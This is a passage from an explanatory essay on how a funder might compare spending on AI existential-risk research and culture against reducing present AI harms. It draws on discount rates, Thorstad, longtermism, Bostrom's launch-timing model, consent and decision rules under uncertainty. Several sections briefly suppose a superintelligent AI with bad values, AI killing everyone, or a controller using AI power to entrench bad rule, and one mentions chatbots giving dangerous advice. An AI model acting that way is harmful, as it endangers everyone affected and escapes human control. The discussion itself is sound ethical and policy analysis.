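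The shape of one curve can make this much difference, so a sixfold overstatement is quite possible. A funder who wants to help people alive at the time could reasonably choose either existential-risk work or malaria nets. The case for existential-risk work is stronger when the alternative is limited to reducing present harms from AI. Suppose $1 billion prevented $20 billion of fraud, a very good return. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that is worth about 1,400 lives, and the break-even point falls to about 0.002 basis points. But this conversion treats a dollar stolen from a poor pensioner the same as a dollar stolen from a millionaire, and it can't measure what is wrong with an unfair decision beyond the money lost.

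### Benefits that arrive later

Malaria nets start saving lives soon after people hang them up, while the culture option may save nobody until the 2040s. Economists handle such delays with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than an earlier one. At 3% a year, a benefit 20 years away is worth

1 ÷ 1.03²⁰ = 0.55,

or 55% of what it would be worth today. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the 3% stands for. The British government's standard rate is 3.5%, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) divides it into 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of catastrophe and 2% for economic growth.

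Growth matters because people will probably be richer later, and an extra $100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. This is a good reason to discount money that people would lose to fraud in 2047, but not to discount their lives, since higher incomes don't make a year of life less enjoyable. The Treasury therefore leaves growth out when it discounts health and lives, and uses a rate of 1.5% a year. At that rate, a life saved in 20 years counts for 74% of one saved now.

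The allowance for catastrophe covers the chance that the benefit never arrives. A flood defence does no good if something else destroys the town first. The Treasury's 1% allowance covers a range of unpredictable disruptions and is not an estimate of extinction risk. A 1% annual risk of extinction would add up to 63% over a century. The leverage figures already allow for research that arrives too late, so the $1 billion funder's discount rate should cover only other causes of failure, to avoid counting the same risk twice.

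Pure impatience means preferring a benefit sooner even when the later benefit is certain and nobody will be richer by then. Individuals often feel this way about their own lives, but impatience is harder to defend when the later benefit goes to someone else. A discount of 3% a year for impatience alone would make one death today matter more than 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. For projects that last more than 50 years, the Treasury asks officials to repeat the calculation without the discount for impatience. It cites the Stern Review on climate change, which found discounting for impatience ethically indefensible where it causes large, irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones.

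The right discount rate is still in dispute. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend 3% for most projects. They would keep the 0.5% for impatience, although they note that some views of welfare support zero and that good evidence of what society prefers is scarce. They recommend 1.5% for projects that protect society from severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, because the benefits are largest when society is worst off and needs them most. Work to prevent an AI catastrophe looks like a candidate for this lower rate.

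The table shows how discounting affects the running example if the funder's options save lives 2, 8 and 20 years from now in the early, middle and late scenarios. The figures are in basis points at 30/35/35.

| Discount rate | Research | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.36 | 1.55 |
| 0.5% | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| 1.5% | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 3% | 1.18 | 1.08 |

Research and culture both stay well above 0.24 at every discount rate, so discounting does little to help the case for the present-harms option. It affects the choice between research and culture more, because most of culture's benefits come later, and at a 3% rate research moves ahead.

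### Why a dangerous future is worth less

If later generations count, which is a separate moral question, preventing extinction also protects everyone who would have lived afterwards. Many writers conclude that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable, especially if the risk is high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk weakens this conclusion. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

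Let each century of human life have the same value, and suppose that humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century. The chance of surviving the first century is (1 − r), the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these gives the expected length of the future in centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect 999.

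Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk but doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth 1 ÷ r centuries, which is this century plus the (1 − r) ÷ r expected afterwards. The gain is therefore

f × r × (1 ÷ r) = f centuries.

The risk cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save. If r is 20% and f is one half, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 90%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 centuries. Halving a risk of 2% would gain the same amount.

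Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions raise the value of reducing existential risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains the equivalent of 0.5 centuries at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5 centuries. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains only five-ninths of a century in the original model.

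This result doesn't favour the present-harms option. Suppose 8.3 billion people are alive at any time, a child saved now gains 60 years of life, and the average victim of extinction loses 40. The break-even point for $1 billion then depends on which people the funder counts and what happens to the risk later.

| Who counts | Extinction risk after this century | Break-even (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
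| People alive at the time | makes no difference | 0.36 |
| Everyone | 20% per century | 0.03 |
| Everyone | 0.1% per century | 0.0001 |

Even with a constant 20% risk, counting later generations makes the test about twelve times easier for existential-risk work to pass. Thorstad argues that this work lacks astronomical value, but he accepts that it may still be valuable. The last row of the table shows why the future level of risk matters so much.

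### Whether the danger will pass

The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points, and survival gives humanity about 1,000 more centuries on average. The expected gain is therefore about 100 centuries, compared with 0.5 if the risk were also 20% in every later century.

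The risk has to fall far and soon for the gain to be large. If later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the gain is 10 centuries. The next table keeps later risk at 0.1% and varies how long the 20% risk lasts.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Gain from halving this century's risk (centuries) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.5 |

After 20 perilous centuries, humanity would almost certainly be extinct whether or not anyone had made this one safer.

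One reason to expect the risk to fall is that people may learn to handle powerful technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the danger came from gaining power faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united as it matures. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his argument, Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk enough. On unity, he notes that India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government does now. For a country with 5% of the world's people, the factor would be 20. Thorstad therefore reckons that unity could make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to the people in charge, far less than the hypothesis needs. Voters might also reject a government much more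 patient than they were.

A better argument comes from economics. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a society that allocates its resources optimally therefore moves more and more workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises and then falls towards zero.

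Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but doubts that it applies to the dangers people fear most. In the model, risk comes from consumption, as it does when people burn fossil fuels. But the risks of AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology, and safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Societies also don't allocate resources in the best way, since each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety.

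Thorstad leaves out a third argument, that AI itself could end the time of perils. A superintelligent system that did what people wanted might detect engineered viruses early, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Getting through one transition safely could then protect humanity for a very long time, which would make the work of the next few decades enormously important. This argument is the most relevant to the funder, and much better intelligence would plausibly make some risks easier to control.

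But the same AI could invent new kinds of weapons. If several countries had such systems, they might distrust each other as much as nuclear powers do now. If only one did, whoever controlled it could use the same power that stopped other dangers to make a bad government permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. A safe transition could therefore greatly reduce the risk or replace one danger with another, and we have no track record for judging which.

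The funder doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. With a 10% chance that it drops to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, halving this century's risk gains

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 10.45 centuries,

almost all of it from the less likely case. At a 1% chance the gain is about 1.5 centuries, still three times what Thorstad's constant-risk model gives. The smaller that chance becomes, the more the answer depends on whether the funder should trust tiny probabilities at all.

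## Deciding whose interests count and how to act on moral doubt

Counting future generations lowers the break-even point for existential-risk work from a risk reduction of 0.36 basis points to about 0.03, even if extinction risk stays at 20% per century. On the funder's figures, research removes 1.36 basis points, which exceeds both thresholds. Whether future generations count therefore affects the choice only if the funder has overstated research's effect by a factor of between about 4 and 45. The overstatement would have to be larger still if the present-harms option cost more per life saved than malaria nets.

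Other moral disagreements can reverse the ranking regardless of the leverage figures. Someone may think a tiny reduction in everybody's risk can't outweigh a serious wrong to one person, or that it matters who created the risk and who profits from it.

### Longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, even if the "far future" starts only a century from now. They think the expected number of future lives is vast, and that we can predictably improve those lives. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives the arithmetic. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years (10 million centuries), with 10 billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is

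0.001 × 10 million × 10 billion = 100 trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, because people might settle space or create digital minds.

Some of their examples work only with the higher estimate of future lives. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk of extinction this century by about one in 2.2 million. That would save about 200 million lives per $100 if there are 10²⁴ future lives, but only about 0.018 if there are 100 trillion, slightly fewer than the 0.025 they give for the best ways of helping people now. The funder's case depends less on the number of future lives, because the research option would save about 1,400 lives per $100 even with the lower figure. The leverage estimate is the weaker part of that calculation.

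Longtermism also doesn't depend entirely on preventing extinction. A superintelligent system with bad values could fill the future with miserable lives, which matters even to people who see no value in creating extra happy lives. In 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves says we could plausibly raise average well-being over a very long period without changing how many people exist.

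Greaves and MacAskill still have to show that we ought to do what is best for the far future. They argue that we should choose one of the best actions when these have much better effects than all others, require little sacrifice from us, and violate no serious moral constraint. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects this principle, partly because of Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different policy would eventually produce different people. Someone born into a bad future can't complain that we made them worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies that the principle is very modest, since even moderate opponents of consequentialism let high enough stakes override serious constraints.

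To a longtermist, the date of the danger matters mainly because it changes which work is useful. A catastrophe in 2045 would destroy almost as much of the future as one in 2028, but on the funder's figures a later date favours culture over research.

### People who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate the view's appeal in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* with a case from the economist Partha Dasgupta. We can either save a dying person, who will then live 50 more happy years, or let them die and create someone else who will live 50 equally happy years. The total well-being is the same, but many people feel a stronger duty to save the person who already exists. Nobody would miss out if we didn't create the second person.

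On the strictest person-affecting views, only people alive today count. A danger in 2120 then hardly matters, because almost everyone alive now will be dead by that time. A danger in 2045 matters less than one in 2028, because fewer of today's people will be alive and those who are will have fewer years to lose. If deaths in the late scenario count half as much for these reasons, the research option is worth 1.30 basis points and culture 1.20, so research moves ahead. Research leads whenever the late scenario counts for less than about two-thirds of its full weight.

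A broader version includes everyone who will exist whatever we do. A child born in 2090 then counts as much as a child born today, and delay alone doesn't make a catastrophe less serious. But it is hard to say who these people are, because our choices affect who is born (the non-identity problem). Several generations after a large policy, there may be nobody alive who would have been born without it.

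Beard and Kaczmarek defend a more moderate preference for the present. They imagine injured miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, connected by a one-way tunnel from A to B. Anyone can help the miners in B, but only people in A can help the miners in A. They think people in A should care more about the miners there, although every miner's life is equally valuable. Time works the same way, because people in the future can help one another but can't help us.

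This argument is weaker for a danger in 2028 than for one in 2045, because people in the 2030s can help prevent only the later one. It also barely weakens the case for preventing extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a preference for the present makes small improvements to a distant future much less important, but that whether there will be a future at all still matters greatly.

### When delay has victims

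A person-affecting view can also favour building superintelligence sooner. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building such a system to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. The paper considers only people alive today, although Bostrom helped establish the longtermist case for reducing existential risk.

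His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death stays as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they can expect about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33%.

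Waiting may make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime, at 2.5% a year in the model. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for different initial risks and rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
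| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the model favours launching once it reaches about 19%, however high it was at first. Another year's wait would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die who could otherwise have had a very long life. (One published figure is wrong. For a 95% initial risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 31 years, not 14.3.)

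Other assumptions change the best length of delay but don't remove the trade-off. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting later years by 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could push AI work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He adds that his analysis alone doesn't justify any particular policy. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) goes further and supports faster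 development because of the medicine and prosperity it could bring to billions of living people.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores consent and most of what living people care about. He argues that many want humanity to survive them, and that few would accept a large risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. In the LessWrong thread on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, commenters added that an AI disaster could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the system enslaved everyone else. Another complained that the paper treats anti-ageing medicine developed without superintelligence as a side case. Bostrom agreed that such medicine would justify a longer wait. He said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it might form part of a more plausible view.

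The model's use of average lifespans is also hard to accept. Bostrom notes that its risk figure can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to certainly killing 19% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Anyone who would refuse to kill the 19% needs a reason to accept the gamble, which also risks ending humanity.

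These objections undermine Bostrom's high risk thresholds, but delay can still lead to deaths. If a six-week delay applied worldwide and superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death in those weeks, about 7 million people would die because of the delay. It would have to reduce extinction risk by about 9 basis points to save as many of the people alive today. For a longtermist who expects humanity to last a million years, a reduction of about 0.001 basis points would make up for the lost six weeks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

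Bostrom's model strongly supports safety research that doesn't slow AI down. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 50% shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. On his assumptions, the culture option could do harm if it leads companies to postpone releases. A late arrival would give researchers more time, but on the same assumptions, at a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than a third of the people alive in January 2027 would die before 2045.

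### The claims of people harmed now

Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Many of them compare one person's complaint with another's instead of adding up small benefits to many people. The research option lowers each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.0136 percentage points. Someone with 40 years left gains, on average,

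0.000136 × 40 years = about two days.

A pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam, or a patient who dies because a chatbot gave him dangerous advice, loses far more than two days. If the present-harms option would prevent these losses, a contractualist may put it first even though research helps 8.3 billion people.

Critics object that this reasoning would also stop us from vaccinating a population, because each person's expected benefit is small. But without vaccines, some people will almost certainly die, and each of them would have a powerful complaint. Research on existential risk will probably save nobody, but it has a small chance of saving everyone. Some philosophers add up claims that are similarly serious. For them, the answer depends on whether a death in an unlikely catastrophe gives rise to as serious a claim as a death that is almost certain to happen to someone.

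Rights-based views also distinguish between helping people and wronging them. A bank wrongs an applicant if it unlawfully refuses them a loan because of their race, but a charity doesn't wrong them by spending its money elsewhere, although it may still have a strong reason to help. The applicant's right gives the bank a duty to stop and the government a duty to enforce the law, but it doesn't by itself determine what a donor should fund.

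People have stronger complaints against AI companies if the danger comes early. If a company imposes a 5% risk of death on everyone before 2030, someone with 40 years left loses an average of two years, and all the potential victims are already alive. Their claim on the funder is much weaker, because even in the early scenario research reduces the risk by only 3 basis points, which gives each of them about four more days on average. If the danger won't arise until 2100, most of its victims haven't been born, and a view that favours identifiable people gives present harms even more priority.

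### Who profits and who bears the risk

Suppose an AI launch carries a 1% risk of killing everyone and would make an employee $10 million richer. She might decide the risk is worth taking. A farmer in Malawi who owns no shares and will never use the product bears the same risk. The launch could be unjust to him even if its expected value for humanity is positive.

Bostrom leaves this question outside his paper, although he notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits. He considers giving extra weight to the worst-off and concludes that this favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. But his conclusion assumes that they would receive the new treatments. If the treatments went to rich people first, the poor would share the risk from the start and might die before they benefited.

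Someone who puts justice first may want AI companies to pay for safety research themselves, and donors to give to people the companies have harmed. The later the danger comes, the harder it is to hold the companies responsible. If it comes in 2028, most of the people who profited will still be alive, and a government can tax them beforehand to pay for prevention. If it comes in 2060, they may have spent the money decades earlier. This is a reason to collect the money now, for example through a levy on AI companies that funds later safety work.

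### Imposing risk without consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the car across a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first, but AI companies haven't asked the 8 billion people they may be putting at risk.

No activity is free of risk, so Häggström looks for a limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average, but he doesn't think this calculation is enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström points out that nobody should apply such a limit separately to each new model, because if every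 release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people impose risks on one another all the time, for instance by driving to work or passing on flu. That is a good reply to anyone who would ban all risk imposed without consent. But a driver imposes a very small risk, accepts similar risks from other drivers, and has to follow laws and carry insurance. None of this is true of a company that creates a risk of several per cent for the whole world.

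Requiring every individual's consent wouldn't work either, because any one person could block any large project. Häggström instead wants democratic consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population. Voters would need to be well informed, and AI risk would have to be central to their elections. No institution can hold such a vote today. National laws are a partial substitute, but a government can't consent for people in other countries.

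A company and a charity therefore have different duties. The company creates the risk, so it can't justify a launch just by showing that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Häggström thinks developers must first show convincingly that the risk is small. A company may reply that a rival would build the same system anyway. If so, stopping would do less good, but the company still wouldn't have anyone's consent to the risk.

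A charity that buys malaria nets instead of funding safety research doesn't change the existential risk, and giving 30% of its money to present harms doesn't violate anyone's rights. It therefore has more freedom to choose between good causes than a government, which can restrict what companies do. The charity loses some of that freedom if its grants speed up dangerous development or its endowment profits from AI shares. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

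If the danger is close, there may be no time to get democratic consent before a company launches an AI system. That lack of time is a reason for the company to wait and doesn't give it permission to launch. A later danger leaves time for laws and elections, but many of the people at risk will be too young to vote or not yet born.

### Acting while unsure

The funder may find several of these views plausible. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that longtermism is right, a 30% chance that the strict person-affecting view is right, and a 30% chance that the right view is a "claims view" that combines the contractualist and justice-based concerns.

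One procedure is to maximise expected moral value, treating the credence in each moral view as its probability. If the funder measures everything in lives, longtermism dominates the result. With 100 trillion future lives, the research option saves about 14 billion lives, compared with 200,000 for the present-harms option, so even 1% credence in longtermism adds about 140 million lives in favour of research.

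But a contractualist doesn't measure wrongs in lives saved, and the funder has no way to say how many lives equal one unmet claim. The funder can avoid the question by rescaling each view so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The scores below are invented but follow the rankings above. Culture gets some credit on the claims view because it also helps prevent ordinary harms.

| View | Credence | Research | Culture | Present harms |
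|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism | 40% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Person-affecting | 30% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Claims | 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Expected score | | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Culture now ranks first, and present harms would overtake it only if credence in the claims view rose above about 58%. But the rescaling gives every view equal stakes, and a longtermist will object that this reduces billions of lives to a single point. The scores also depend on which options are listed. Adding a terrible option, such as paying companies to race faster, could move the other scores closer together on one view and leave them unchanged on another.

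A moral parliament avoids the need for a common scale. The funder imagines 100 delegates, 40 of them longtermists and 30 from each of the other two views, who bargain over the budget. Under simple majority rule, the longtermists and the person-affecting delegates could together vote to give present harms nothing. One solution is for delegates to bargain as if a lottery would settle any vote, with each proposal's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The minority then has something to trade. It might accept less money for present harms if the others agree to fund incident reporting and refuse grants that subsidise AI companies.

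The result depends on how the funder imagines the bargaining, and one faction can still dominate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested that this had happened to Bostrom, and that a full parliament would have added more warnings to the paper.

A third procedure is to split the budget among the views in proportion to their credence and spend each share on the options that rank highest under that view. This is easier to carry out than a parliament and protects minority views. But it can miss good compromises, and the split ignores how much is at stake under each view.

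### A split with 30% for present harms

If the funder divides $1 billion in proportion to its credences, longtermism gets $400 million and spends it on culture. The person-affecting view gets $300 million and spends it on research, which it ranks slightly above culture. The claims view spends its $300 million on present harms. If returns are constant, the existential-risk work removes

0.4 × 1.55 + 0.3 × 1.36 = 1.03 basis points.

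Spending the whole budget on the same mix of culture and research would remove 1.47 basis points of risk. Spending 30% on reducing present harms instead therefore gives up 0.44 basis points, or about 365,000 lives on average among people alive at the time. At the cost of saving a life with malaria nets, $300 million would save 60,000 lives. Someone who only counts lives and trusts the funder's figures should reject this split.

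A funder could still justify it by taking the claims view seriously and not basing every decision on the views with the largest numbers. Diminishing returns might also justify it. The $300 million for present harms saves as many lives as removing 0.07 basis points of existential risk. If the last $300 million spent on existential risk would achieve less than that, even a longtermist might agree to give it up, unless it could be saved for better projects later. That $300 million would have to do less than a sixth as much good as the average, which is possible if skilled researchers are scarce. A funder whose fortune came from AI shares might also owe something to people those companies harmed.

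The funder should not give each option about a third just because there are three. The split also depends on how the funder groups the views. If it treated contractualism, rights and justice as separate views and gave each 20% credence, present harms could get 60% instead of 30%. It should therefore settle its credences before it sees which option gains from them.

The date of the danger can change the split even if the credences stay the same. Suppose the slow forecaster is right and the late danger would arise only after almost everyone alive today had died. For someone who counts only today's people, research is then worth 0.30 basis points and culture about 0.33, both below the break-even point of 0.36. If the money could save lives as cheaply as malaria nets, the person-affecting share would also move to present harms, and that option would receive $600 million.

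## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are unreliable

The comparisons so far depend on probabilities that nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use such estimates of extinction risk at all. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents to similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. AI forecasters have no comparable theory of technological progress and politics, so they must rely on their own judgment.

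Forecasters' estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records can't show whom to trust on rare events either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Someone could therefore exaggerate every rare danger for a whole career without it being detectable from their scores.

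Their argument is about governments, which must justify restrictions to the people they restrict. They accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers, such as the funder, and that people can forecast AI milestones with some skill. The funder's 30/35/35 split is partly a milestone forecast, although "able to cause an existential catastrophe" is much vaguer than a test score. The criticism applies more strongly to the leverage figures, because nobody has a track record of predicting how many basis points of risk a grant will remove.

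In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the same two writers recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They expect measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical experts in government to help whatever AI turns out to be. They also cautiously recommend promoting open models, though they accept that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They want policies to be at least harmless if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Promoting open models may fail that test, so the recommendation makes sense only to someone who thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely.

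### Ignoring a probability is a bet

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements for nuclear facilities because it couldn't quantify the risk. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2011) criticises the apparent belief that a problem matters only if someone can measure it precisely. Leaving attacks out of a statement has much the same effect on a decision as setting their probability to zero.

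A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restricting AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The essay puts the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable principle for legislation, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two voluntary programmes.

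Given the funder's leverage figures, anyone who puts the whole $1 billion into culture is acting as if the early scenario had a probability below about 35%. The economist Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his Labradors react to cars and strangers. That doesn't mean the dogs know the odds, or that anyone should act on the inferred numbers. Sunstein defends the concept of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities.

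The funder can't avoid betting, but it can look for a bet that depends less on the exact probabilities.

### Three rules for one budget

Suppose returns are proportional to spending, so half the money does half as much good. Putting everything into culture then has the highest expected value, because it removes 1.55 basis points of risk, compared with 1.36 for putting everything into research. Any mixture has a lower expected value than culture alone, and this would change only if the two options tied.

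Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. Here it favours culture, which removes 0.5 basis points in its worst case, the early scenario, while research removes 0.3 in its worst case, the late scenario.

Under minimax regret, a funder calculates how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario (its regret), then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the danger comes early, choosing culture gives the funder 0.5 instead of 3, a regret of 2.5. Choosing research has its largest regret in the late scenario, where the funder gets 0.3 instead of 2, a regret of 1.7. The funder would therefore choose research under this rule.

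Under both rules, a funder who can divide the money does better by splitting it. If a share s goes to research, the mixture removes 0.5 + 2.5s basis points in the early scenario and 2 − 1.7s in the late one. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when they are equal, at s = 1.5 ÷ 4.2, or about 36%. The regret is 2.5(1 − s) in the early scenario and 1.7s in the late one, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at s = 2.5 ÷ 4.2, or about 60%.

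| Share for research | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.36 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 36% | 1.4 | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 1.6 |
| 0% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.55 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In this example, the cautious choice of moving 36% of the money from culture to research nearly triples the worst-case value and lowers expected value by only 0.07 basis points.

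### How the list of scenarios changes the answer

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, but they depend heavily on how the funder describes the problem. Suppose the funder splits the late scenario into two equally likely cases, a danger in 2040 or later and no danger at all. If the averages stay the same, culture removes 4 basis points when the danger comes and research removes 0.6. Neither removes anything if there is no danger, so their worst cases are equal and maximin ranks them the same. Research's largest regret rises from 1.7 to 3.4, so minimax regret now favours culture.

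Adding an option that none of the three rules would select can also change which option minimax regret selects. For example, an endowment locked until 2040 might remove 4 basis points in the original late scenario and nothing in the others. With the endowment added, research's regret in that scenario becomes 3.7, while culture's largest regret is still 2.5, so minimax regret now selects culture.

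The result of maximin also depends on whether it compares the good done or the danger left. Suppose the existential risk is 10% if the danger comes early and 3% otherwise. The early scenario is the worst whatever the funder does. In that scenario, funding research lowers the risk to 9.97% and funding culture lowers it to 9.995%, so maximin applied to the danger left favours putting everything into research.

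When probabilities are missing, some people treat every scenario as equally likely. With three scenarios, culture beats research by 1.5 to 1.43. But if the funder lists 2027, 2028 and 2029 separately, the early years get three-fifths of the weight and research beats culture by 2.06 to 1.1. Sunstein calls this approach essentially arbitrary. Expected value avoids these problems as long as changing the list of scenarios doesn't change the probabilities.

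### Ranges instead of single numbers

A funder may know too little to settle on a probability of 30% but enough to rule out 1% and 99%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and it could be as high as four in six if the unseen sides all have stars. A single estimate of one in three, based on the proportion of stars you have seen, would leave out this range. Lohn calls the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

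A single probability doesn't distinguish belief that a catastrophe will happen from a lack of evidence against it. In one study, a group of people worried about AI put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it.

Asking experts what they mean by their estimates is therefore worthwhile. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they don't know what to believe about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they are certain that the remainder points to safety, the combined figure falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the method. Lohn accepts that these techniques can produce strange results and that using them still means trying to quantify the unknowable.

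Suppose the funder puts the probability of the early scenario between 20% and 50% and divides the remainder equally between the other two. Research is then worth between 1.12 and 1.83 basis points and culture between 1.25 and 1.70, and neither is better across the whole range. Some philosophers would say the funder may choose either. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the higher minimum expected value, which is culture (1.25 against 1.12). If the funder can mix the options, putting 39% into research and the rest into culture gives about 1.47 basis points whatever the probability of the early scenario.

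A range of estimates can sometimes settle a question without probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting even at the low end. Similarly, research removes at least 0.3 basis points in each of the funder's three scenarios, and culture at least 0.5, so both exceed the break-even point of 0.24 whatever probabilities the funder gives the scenarios.

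### Testing a plan against many models

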